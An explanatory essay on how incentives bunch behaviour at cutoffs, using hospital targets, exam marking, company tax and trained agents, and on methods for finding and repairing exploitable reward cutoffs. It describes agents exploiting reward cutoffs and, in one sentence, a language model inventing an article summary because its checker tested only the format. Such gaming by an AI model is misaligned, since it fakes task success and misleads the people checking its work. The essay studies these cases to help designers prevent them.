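Since 2004, hospitals in England have had a target to admit emergency department patients to a ward, discharge them or transfer them within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% of patients at first and 95% from late 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week lost about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours, more than twice the average payment of $140 for treating a patient. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

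In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a large spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour target. A major American hospital without the target had no such spike. To estimate the distribution without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400 minutes. This assumes that hospitals didn't move staff away from patients outside that window to speed up those near the limit.

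The target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected, and by an average of 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then.

Patients who stay longer are more likely to need admission. If staff shorten some of their stays from five hours to just under four, the admission rate just before the cutoff rises even if every patient gets the same treatment as before. To measure how the target changed treatment, the researchers subtracted this effect, assuming that the patients with shortened stays were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. As a test, they applied the same calculation to characteristics the target couldn't have changed, such as age, and found little sign of a problem.

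Doctors responded partly by admitting more patients and sending fewer home, since the time counted toward the target ends at admission. The extra patients received no statistically detectable increase in inpatient care, so the researchers think these admissions served only to meet the target. The admissions still raised the government's inpatient payments to hospitals by about 5%.

False reporting seems to have been rare. If staff had been making up times, some final digits would probably have been too common, and a test for this suggested that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, though they could have avoided the penalty by falsifying a few records.

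Despite the unnecessary admissions, affected patients were 14% less likely to die within 30 days. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The extra admissions don't seem to explain the drop in deaths, because it didn't vary with how crowded the wards were, even though crowding changed how many extra admissions the target caused. The drop did vary with how severe patients' conditions were, as did the amount by which the target shortened their stays. Most of the improvement was among patients with conditions that benefit from quick treatment.

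According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the fall in one-year mortality from 9% to 8.7% meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost was between £20,000 and £30,000 for each year of life in good health, about what the health service routinely accepts for new treatments. Two of the three researchers work at the institute. The mortality estimate assumes that the patients who moved were typical, and it is too high if staff tended to hurry through late patients who were less ill in ways the records don't show. The calculation also holds staffing and computer systems as they were, so it doesn't compare England with and without a target from the start.

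A spike just inside a limit is therefore poor evidence that a rule has failed. The four-hour limit was arbitrary, and doctors distorted some decisions to meet it, but stays became shorter, as the designers wanted.

### Exam marking in New York

Teachers who marked New York's Regents exams pushed scores over the cutoff. Students had to pass these exams in five core subjects to graduate from high school, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65 out of 100. Until 2012, teachers marked the papers at the students' own schools. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford University's education school, reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

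In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have been just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all the tests. Students could hardly have produced the resulting spike in scores at the cutoffs, because only markers had the charts that converted raw points into final scores.

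In maths and science, the rules made this easy by requiring schools to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64, just short of a pass. Even honest re-marking of this kind produces too many passes, because it can catch errors that wrongly failed a student but not errors that wrongly passed one. In 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the papers at central locations.

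Dee and colleagues found that neither teachers' performance pay nor schools' ratings explained the pattern. They think many teachers wanted to help students who had narrowly failed. Teachers raised 24% of borderline scores at the median school in the fifth with the least manipulation, compared with almost 60% at the median school in the fifth with the most.

Not all the students benefited. A raised score made a student 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma. The researchers believe that some students moved on without properly learning the introductory material. Their scores no longer reflected what they knew, and the students were among those who relied on the scores to plan their next courses.

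### Profits on paper

Pakistan's company tax produced bunching at a kink, although bunching at kinks is usually weak. In most of the years Waseem studied, a company paid 35% of its profit or 0.5% of its sales, whichever was higher. The kink is where the two amounts are equal, which happens when profit is 1.43% of sales.

A company with sales of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 4 million would owe 1.4 million in tax if it reported its profit honestly. It could cut its tax to 500,000 by inventing enough costs to reduce its reported profit to 1.43 million. Reporting even less profit would save nothing, because the tax on sales would still be 500,000.

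Waseem found a sharp spike at a profit rate of 1.43%. Small new companies paid only 20% on profits, which put their kink at 2.5%, and they bunched there instead. The spike at 1.43% disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the tax on sales. In 2010, the rate on sales doubled and the spike moved to 2.86%. Because the spike changed with the tax rules, it is very unlikely to have been a coincidence in the distribution of profits.

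The companies were almost certainly adjusting their accounts rather than their production. The kink barely changes the incentive to produce, so without evasion, output would have to be implausibly sensitive to tax to explain the spike. Small companies and retailers, which find it easier to hide income, also bunched more. Assuming production didn't change, Waseem calculates that the kink changed hidden profit by 15% to 67% of taxable profit, depending on the group.

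More companies reported profit rates between zero and 1.43% when there was no tax on sales. The minimum tax removed their reason to hide the last part of their profits, so they reported more of them. Most companies in the spike still understated their profits, but by less than they would have under a tax on profits alone.

### Paying to cross a decision boundary

Computer scientists study the same problem as strategic classification. In the model by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a player called the Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people according to their features. The other player, the Contestant, has features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. If acceptance is worth $b$, the Contestant chooses the $y$ that maximises

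$$b\,f(y) - c(x, y),$$

where $f(y)$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The Jury wants its decisions to be right for the original features $x$, so it has to choose a rule knowing that people will respond to it.

The bonus example fits this model. Suppose the Jury wants to accept people who would have scored at least 60 without extra effort. With a cutoff of 60, it also accepts everyone who started between 50 and 60. If it raises the cutoff to 70, people who started between 60 and 70 study until they reach 70, and people who started below 60 find that too expensive. The Jury now accepts exactly the people it wanted, although many of them have to spend up to 1,000 to raise scores that already met its standard of 60.

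This solution depends on everyone being able to adjust. If 60% can't, the cutoff of 70 wrongly rejects 180 of the 300 people who started between 60 and 70, while the original cutoff wrongly accepts only 120. With an even spread of people, raising the cutoff reduces mistakes only if fewer than half can't adjust. In Pakistan, most people in the dominated ranges did not adjust.

Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost is separable, which essentially means that it is a number that depends only on the new features minus one that depends only on the old. The cost of studying is separable because it is 100 times the new score minus 100 times the old one. They also show that finding the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a rule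 that no small change would improve can't be done efficiently in general, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

The model assumes that every change is misleading, because the Jury tries to judge only the original features. That is reasonable for false accounts or inflated marks, but wrong for emergency departments, where the target was meant to change how long patients stayed. It is usually wrong for reward functions too. For example, the altitude an aircraft would have chosen without the penalty doesn't matter, as long as it flies safely with it.

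### How far the comparison with trained agents goes

A jump gives a person and an agent the same incentive. An employee $D$ points short of the cutoff should study if the bonus is more than 100 times $D$. The earlier condition for an aircraft without noise to respect the altitude limit, a penalty $J$ greater than $kD$, has the same form. Kleven and Waseem's finding that modest sensitivity can produce huge spikes also applies to agents. A large jump and little reward lost in approaching it are enough to make an agent fly right at the edge, even if it isn't unusually good at finding loopholes.

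However, a spike in tax data contains thousands of people with different jobs and costs, most of whom make one decision a year. Their differences make a smooth curve plausible. Training refines a single policy over many attempts, and that policy's altitudes needn't follow a smooth curve even without a cutoff. In Chase, an agent might spend most of its time near 60 because the other jet does. A researcher who applied the bunching formula to its flights could mistake this for a response to the limit at 50.

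A developer can retrain the agent without the cutoff and compare the results, which economists can rarely do. Kleven and Waseem had a tax reform to rely on, but Gruber and colleagues had no reliable data from before the target was introduced.

People and agents also get stuck for different reasons. A taxpayer in a dominated range can read the schedule, or hear about it from an accountant, and move to the cutoff the following year. An agent that starts too far from a cutoff may never get a useful signal. The results also look different, because when 60% of people can't adjust, the gap stays 60% full, whereas a single agent either finds the better side or doesn't. Many training runs give a mix of successes and failures that looks more like a population, but the runs usually differ only by chance. Taxpayers also have no obvious equivalent of the bidding agents that overshot a cutoff and couldn't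 get back.

A self-employed person can report exactly 300,000 on a tax return, but an aircraft in turbulent air flies with a margin, so its flights will be spread out above the cutoff instead of forming a sharp spike.

False reporting has no counterpart in most simulated control tasks, because the simulator supplies the altitude and the agent can't alter it. A program that compares the altitude with 50 also leaves no room for the leniency a teacher can show towards a near miss. Language models are closer to the institutional cases. The model that invented a summary of a missing article, because the checking script tested only the format, did much the same as a company that invents costs. When another language model marks the answers, borderline cases depend on a judgement, as they did in New York.

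## Finding and repairing exploitable cutoffs

A designer can look for faulty cutoffs before training by reading the reward function, or after training by measuring where the agent spends its time. The right repair depends on whether the reward is wrong or is correct but hard to learn from.

### Reading the tree before training

Every leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box, so a reviewer can list the lowest and highest value it allows for each feature. With the 30 features of the aircraft tasks, a leaf has 60 possible limits. A path of five tests sets at most five of them, so the reviewer has to decide which of the missing limits matter. One way is to look for the worst situation that passes all the tests, such as a mid-air collision when the only tests are "altitude is at least 50" and "distance is below 43.3".

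The reviewer can also check how much data lies behind each value. Counting timesteps reveals that the high reward in leaf 13 of the Chase tree came from a single moment of flight. The leaf for altitudes below 50 looks better supported, since Bewley and colleagues traced 49 labels behind it. Some of the trajectories that the judge preferred had low estimated returns, so the judge wasn't just choosing good flights over bad ones. But the 49 labels concern only four trajectories, which may share some other fault, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

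Designers can also test a reward function by comparing hand-made trajectories, much as Knox and colleagues compared crashed and parked cars to test driving rewards. In FoodLava, a path that stops just short of the food should score lower than one that enters it, but the first tree that Bewley and Lecue trained with a human rater could have given both paths the same score.

Trees that take images as input have no cutoffs that a person can read. For these trees, Kalra and Brown sorted recorded screens by how strongly a split sent them to the left, then looked at both ends of the list. In Beam Rider, the first split separated screens where the agent hits an enemy ship from screens where it misses. At the next split, the tree had apparently confused a hit with a lost life, since both make the screen flash yellow.

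They could see this fault before training the agents that dodged but never fired. The neural-network reward led to the same behaviour, but nobody could have diagnosed the problem beforehand by inspecting the network.

The faulty leaf may not fully explain why agents stopped firing, because a reward of 1 for being about to hit a ship should still encourage them to shoot. The inspection showed that the reward was wrong, but a reviewer would have struggled to predict this behaviour from it.

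The same method exposed leaves that no screen ever reached, including two of the four in the Breakout tree. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty that pushed each split to use both sides equally often, though this doesn't ensure that the right screens reach each leaf. Average scores with the blended reward rose from 20 to 84 in Breakout but fell from 237 to 40 in Beam Rider, where the confusion about the yellow flash remained.

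Inspection also gets harder as trees grow. Kalra and Brown could explain how a tree with three splits recognised the handwritten digits 0 to 3. Their tree for all ten digits had 15 splits, and they found it hard to tell how it sorted the digits.

### Measuring behaviour after training

An agent's total reward can hide what it did. Take the invented rules from the start, with −100 per step below altitude 50, −10 when high and near, and −50 when high and far. Two flights of 20 steps can earn the same total:

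| | Steps low | Steps high and far | Steps high and near | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but safe pursuit | 0 | 9 | 11 | −560 |
| Fast pursuit below the limit | 4 | 0 | 16 | −560 |

Bewley and Lecue made this breakdown for every episode of training. One chart shows the number of steps in each leaf, and another multiplies those steps by the leaf's value to show where the reward came from. The charts showed that the RoboCar agent had settled in two moderate leaves. In a successful FoodLava run, the agent split its time about equally between two leaves at episode 100, and the food leaf began to dominate only around episode 250. The charts also showed that the agent's occasional failures came from getting stuck in one other leaf.

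To see whether an agent stays close to a cutoff, a developer can record its distance from the cutoff at every step and plot the distribution. Time per leaf doesn't show this. For a cutoff deep in the tree, the plot should include only the steps that reach it, because the cutoff has no effect on the others.

To check whether the cutoff caused a cluster just above 50, the developer can move the cutoff to 60, retrain and see whether the cluster moves too. The developer still has to decide whether flying that close is bad.

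### Soft splits

A soft split replaces the switch at a cutoff $c$ with a sigmoid curve:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x-c)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of the reward that comes from the upper side, and $\beta$ is the steepness. At the cutoff, each side contributes half. In a tree with several splits, each leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the reward is the weighted average of all the leaf values.

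Suppose the upper side is worth $J = 10$ points and the lower side nothing, each unit of height costs $k = 1$ point, and the agent can go at most 5 units below the cutoff. Above the cutoff, it should climb until another unit adds exactly as much reward as it costs:

$$J\beta\,p(1-p) = k.$$

With a steepness of 1, $p(1-p)$ must be 0.1, so $p = 0.887$, which the agent reaches 2.1 units above the cutoff. With a steepness of 10, it settles only 0.46 units above the cutoff. In the last column, the penalty for height starts at the cutoff.

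| Steepness | Where the agent settles | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | At the cutoff | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.46 above | 9.4 |
| 1 | 2.1 above | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 5 below | 6.8 |

A soft split therefore creates a margin even without noise, but the agent still stops near the cutoff. Softening also weakens the limit. With the hard cutoff, the agent benefits from ignoring the limit only if it can descend more than 10 units below it. With a steepness of 1, 6.8 units is enough. At 0.3, the curve is so gentle that the agent always loses more reward by climbing than it gains.

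The slope guides a learner only near the cutoff. With a steepness of 1, the gain from climbing exceeds the height penalty only within 2.1 units of the cutoff. An agent that starts 3 units below the cutoff gains 0.45 points per unit climbed but loses 1 point to the penalty, so it descends.

Kalra and Brown compared the soft output of their trees, which blends all the leaves, with the hard output, which is the value of the most likely leaf. In one set of tests, agents moved around a grid of handwritten digits, where each digit was the true reward for its square. The table gives the share of the best possible return, averaged over 100 grids.

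| Digits | Soft output | Hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

How the leaves stored their values mattered more. In the table, a leaf could take any value between a minimum and a maximum. When each leaf had to choose among the digits instead, returns fell to 71.7% and 79.6%. Soft and hard outputs then did equally well, because the splits had become so steep that the soft output blended very little.

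Kalra and Brown compared the outputs in two Atari games, with and without the penalty for unused branches, and the results were mixed. The soft output had the higher average in two of the four comparisons and the higher interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, in three. Each result came from ten runs, and the spread between runs was usually larger than the average. No tree matched the neural network on the interquartile mean.

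They conclude that smoother rewards tend to train better in complex tasks but are harder to read. They suspect that the hard output gave agents too little to learn from. With the hard output of the 15-split tree, a reviewer can trace any reward through four tests, but the soft output blends all 16 leaves. Reading the tree as if its splits were hard doesn't give the reviewer the reward the agent trains on, which is the blend. The two differ most near a cutoff, where exploits are likely.

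### Potential-based shaping

If the reward is right but an agent can't find its way across a flat region, potential-based shaping can supply directions. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising each state is, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a result that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) restates. Whatever an agent gains on entering a promising state, it gives back on leaving, so over an episode everything cancels except the potential of the starting state.

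Suppose an aircraft starts at altitude 47 and earns 10 points on reaching 50, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is the altitude minus 50. Without shaping, the first step earns nothing in any direction:

| First step | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Climb to 48 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Stay at 47 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Descend to 46 | 0 | −0.6 |

Without shaping, climbing one unit per step earns a discounted total of 8.1, and staying at 47 forever earns 0. Shaping adds 3 to both totals, so climbing remains better by 8.1.

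The small reward for staying put is a problem for a learner that starts by valuing every action at zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can speed up learning in such cases. Here, adding 3 to the potential everywhere except at the end changes the three shaped rewards to 0.9, 0 and −0.9 and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

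How much shaping helps depends on the learner. For learners like REINFORCE, which evaluate each action by all the rewards that follow it, shaping only subtracts a baseline. It helps more with learners that update their estimates one step at a time. It also helps planners that look only a few steps ahead, like the one in the aircraft tasks, because they can then choose plans that bring the agent closer to a good leaf beyond their horizon. But the guarantee covers policies that are optimal over the whole episode, so a bad potential could still make a short-sighted planner choose worse plans.

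*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in episodes of finite length, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the agent has an incentive to end the episode where the potential is high. The potential can change during training, so a designer can improve it as training proceeds.

Ordinary progress bonuses don't have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can make it worthwhile to delay the end of an episode. Giving the bonus only once stops it from accumulating but can still change which trajectory is best. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed a way to convert any bonus into potential form in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimum. The 2022 team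 instead reduced the bonus to zero over the course of training.

A designer can also build the potential from the rules. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) ranks the requirements for a car on a track, with safety first, finishing the lap second and comfort third. With this ranking, the shaping can give little value to a smooth drive that ends in a crash.

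Because shaping preserves the optimum, it also preserves any exploit that is optimal. If a FoodLava leaf extends beyond the food, shaping may help the agent reach the leaf sooner, but the agent still has no reason to go on to the food. Ties inside a leaf also remain.

### Buffers and randomised cutoffs

A safety buffer sets the reward's cutoff some distance inside the real limit. In the earlier example with turbulent air, a penalty of 100 points and a deduction of 1 point per unit of height, the agent aimed 4.9 units above the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 50 to 55 makes it aim at 59.9. It then falls below the real limit of 50 on about 4 steps in ten million, down from 0.7% of steps.

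Getting the same margin without the buffer would take a penalty of about a million points instead of 100. But the buffer makes the agent fly higher and give up five more points per step, so ignoring the limit and flying at altitude 0 becomes slightly more attractive. The smallest penalty that prevents this rises from about 55 to about 60.

A buffer only moves the stopping point, so it can't help when the reward tests the wrong feature. Raising the height limit in LunarLander wouldn't have stopped the craft from descending too fast. A buffer can also rule out good behaviour. If the other jet flies at an altitude of 52, a pursuing aircraft with a cutoff at 55 must either fly higher than the other jet or accept the penalty.

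A designer could instead draw the cutoff at random for each episode without revealing it to the agent. On average, this turns the jump into a slope, much like a soft split. If the cutoff varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, this uncertainty adds to the aircraft's noise, and the best margin rises from 4.9 to 6.5. The aircraft then falls below 50 about 0.06% of the time. A fixed buffer of 1.6 units would give the same margin without making the reward noisy.

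Randomisation is more useful for learning. For the earlier agent, four standard deviations below a cutoff, drawing the cutoff at random with a standard deviation of about 7.7 raises the gradient from 0.0067 to 3.0. Trying a much wider range of altitudes gave the agent the same gain, but required the aircraft to fly erratically. Randomising the cutoff this widely also raises the best margin to about 14 units, so the designer would want to narrow the spread as training goes on.

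### Differences inside a leaf

An agent stops at the edge of a region when every point inside earns the same reward, and making the reward rise across the region removes that tie. If the fuel used for each unit of altitude lowers the reward by 0.001, a bonus of 0.002 per unit up to 300 moves the best altitude from 50, the region's edge, to 300. The agent now stops where the bonus ends, so the designer has to know roughly what altitude is best. Misplacing that endpoint does less harm than misplacing a cutoff, because the reward changes only slightly on either side of it. *DAPO* applies the same idea to long responses with a graded length penalty.

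In a learned tree, the equivalent is to split the best leaf further, which requires comparing options inside it. The usual rule for choosing questions leaves out these comparisons because the tree gives each of two options in the same leaf a 50% chance of winning, so asking about them appears useless. *DT-PBO* therefore reserves some questions for pairs inside the top leaf and picks the pairs most likely to improve the next split. It performed much better with these questions than without. Quadt and colleagues likewise ask about pairs inside a leaf only when that leaf is the current best.

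Both methods compare single options, but for a reward tree, a judge would need to compare trajectories that spend most of their time in the top leaf. Bewley and Lecue moved in this direction by choosing trajectories with high or uncertain estimated returns. They wanted the tree to separate good behaviour from very good behaviour, so that agents wouldn't stagnate at a mediocre level.

### Graded rules over time

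Many rules concern a whole trajectory, such as "always stay above 50" or "return to the centre within 30 steps". Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. One version, signal temporal logic, can also grade how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For the test $x \ge \theta$, *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) gives both a pass/fail result and a graded score, $x - \theta$, which is positive when $x$ is above the threshold. The score for "always" is the lowest graded score along the trajectory, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. A flight at altitudes 60, 52 and 70 scores 2 on "always at least 50".

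Under this score, the agent gains by raising its lowest point, even when that point is already above the limit. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses graded scores to guide exploration more finely. It combines them with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and gives rewards accordingly.

A high average score can hide rule violations. Suppose one policy always clears the limit by 2 units, while another clears it by 10 in 60% of flights and misses it by 5 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 4 against 2, but breaks the rule in 40% of flights. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the rule instead of the average score.

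One way to grade a pass/fail test is to treat each measurement as if it contained noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the chance of passing is a sigmoid curve, as in a soft split. This gives the average effect of a randomised cutoff without having to draw one. In one worked example, an agent has to reach a region between positions 3 and 5 and, if it leaves, return within one time unit. The chance that the agent counts as inside is 50% at the edges, 60% at position 3.1 and 100% from 3.5 to 4.5.

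At position 3.1, the agent satisfies the rule but receives only 0.08 of a possible 0.10 points, because the method accounts for the chance that the agent has left the region. Moving to 3.5 would earn the full reward, and going further would add nothing, so the agent has a reason to keep a margin of half a unit.

In simulations, agents trained with the method satisfied the rules more often than agents trained directly on graded scores. In one task, an agent had to go beyond 3 and then below −3, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and never go beyond 6 in either direction. The comparison tests the whole method, including its memory of past events, so it doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

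*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) presents an earlier method that softens the tests so that a simulator can compute useful derivatives, which are zero for a hard test. In the best case, on tasks where ordinary methods struggled, agents trained this way earned twice the return of agents trained on the pass/fail version. The paper also proves a limit on how far the soft reward can depart from the original, and the designer can adjust this limit. This is a clearer safeguard than softening a reward and hoping that its optimum stays nearby.

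### Relearning the cutoffs

None of these repairs corrects a tree that learned the wrong rule, such as RoboCar's reward for facing away from the goal. New labels on the agent's latest attempts can correct it, because the judge can see in those attempts where the agent is exploiting the reward. The second FoodLava and LunarLander runs improved this way.

Bewley and Lecue made their batches of labels grow during training because a constant rate would have given early trajectories more than their share. Each batch covered only pairs that included a recent trajectory. Their formula gives these batch sizes for a budget of 600 labels, or about an hour of work:

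| Episodes with labelling | Batches | Labels in first batch | Labels in last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 115 |
| 300 | 30 | 1 | 39 |

Spreading the labels over more of training therefore takes no extra labelling time, but the judge has to return 30 times instead of 10, which is a small burden for someone judging a maze task but a larger one for a fighter pilot. Bewley and colleagues used a program as the judge because collecting labels from real pilots would have been expensive and hard to organise. Their 1,000 labels would take a person about 100 minutes at the same pace. Using more than 1,000 brought little improvement, though learning from a program may require fewer labels than learning from people who disagree with one another.

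Bewley and Lecue point out that people may also judge an agent on what it nearly did or seemed about to do, rather than on what it did. A pilot might mark down a flight at altitude 51 because it almost broke the limit of 50. The algorithm could then place the cutoff above 50, creating an unplanned buffer.

Changing the tree also makes learning harder, because it makes estimates of future reward outdated. Bewley and colleagues reduced this problem by using a planner with a separate model of how the aircraft moves. They trained the model beforehand on 100,000 random steps, and changing the tree didn't affect it. In preliminary tests, switching from soft actor-critic to this planner cut the flying needed by orders of magnitude.

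Regrowing the tree at each update also discards any repairs made by hand. Kalra and Brown suggest using human feedback to correct individual splits and leaves of a faulty tree, but leave this to future work. Until someone has tested such a method, a designer who adds a buffer or a missing altitude test has to add it again after every update. The designer also has to inspect the final tree, because a leaf that was safe in the previous version may now have different limits.
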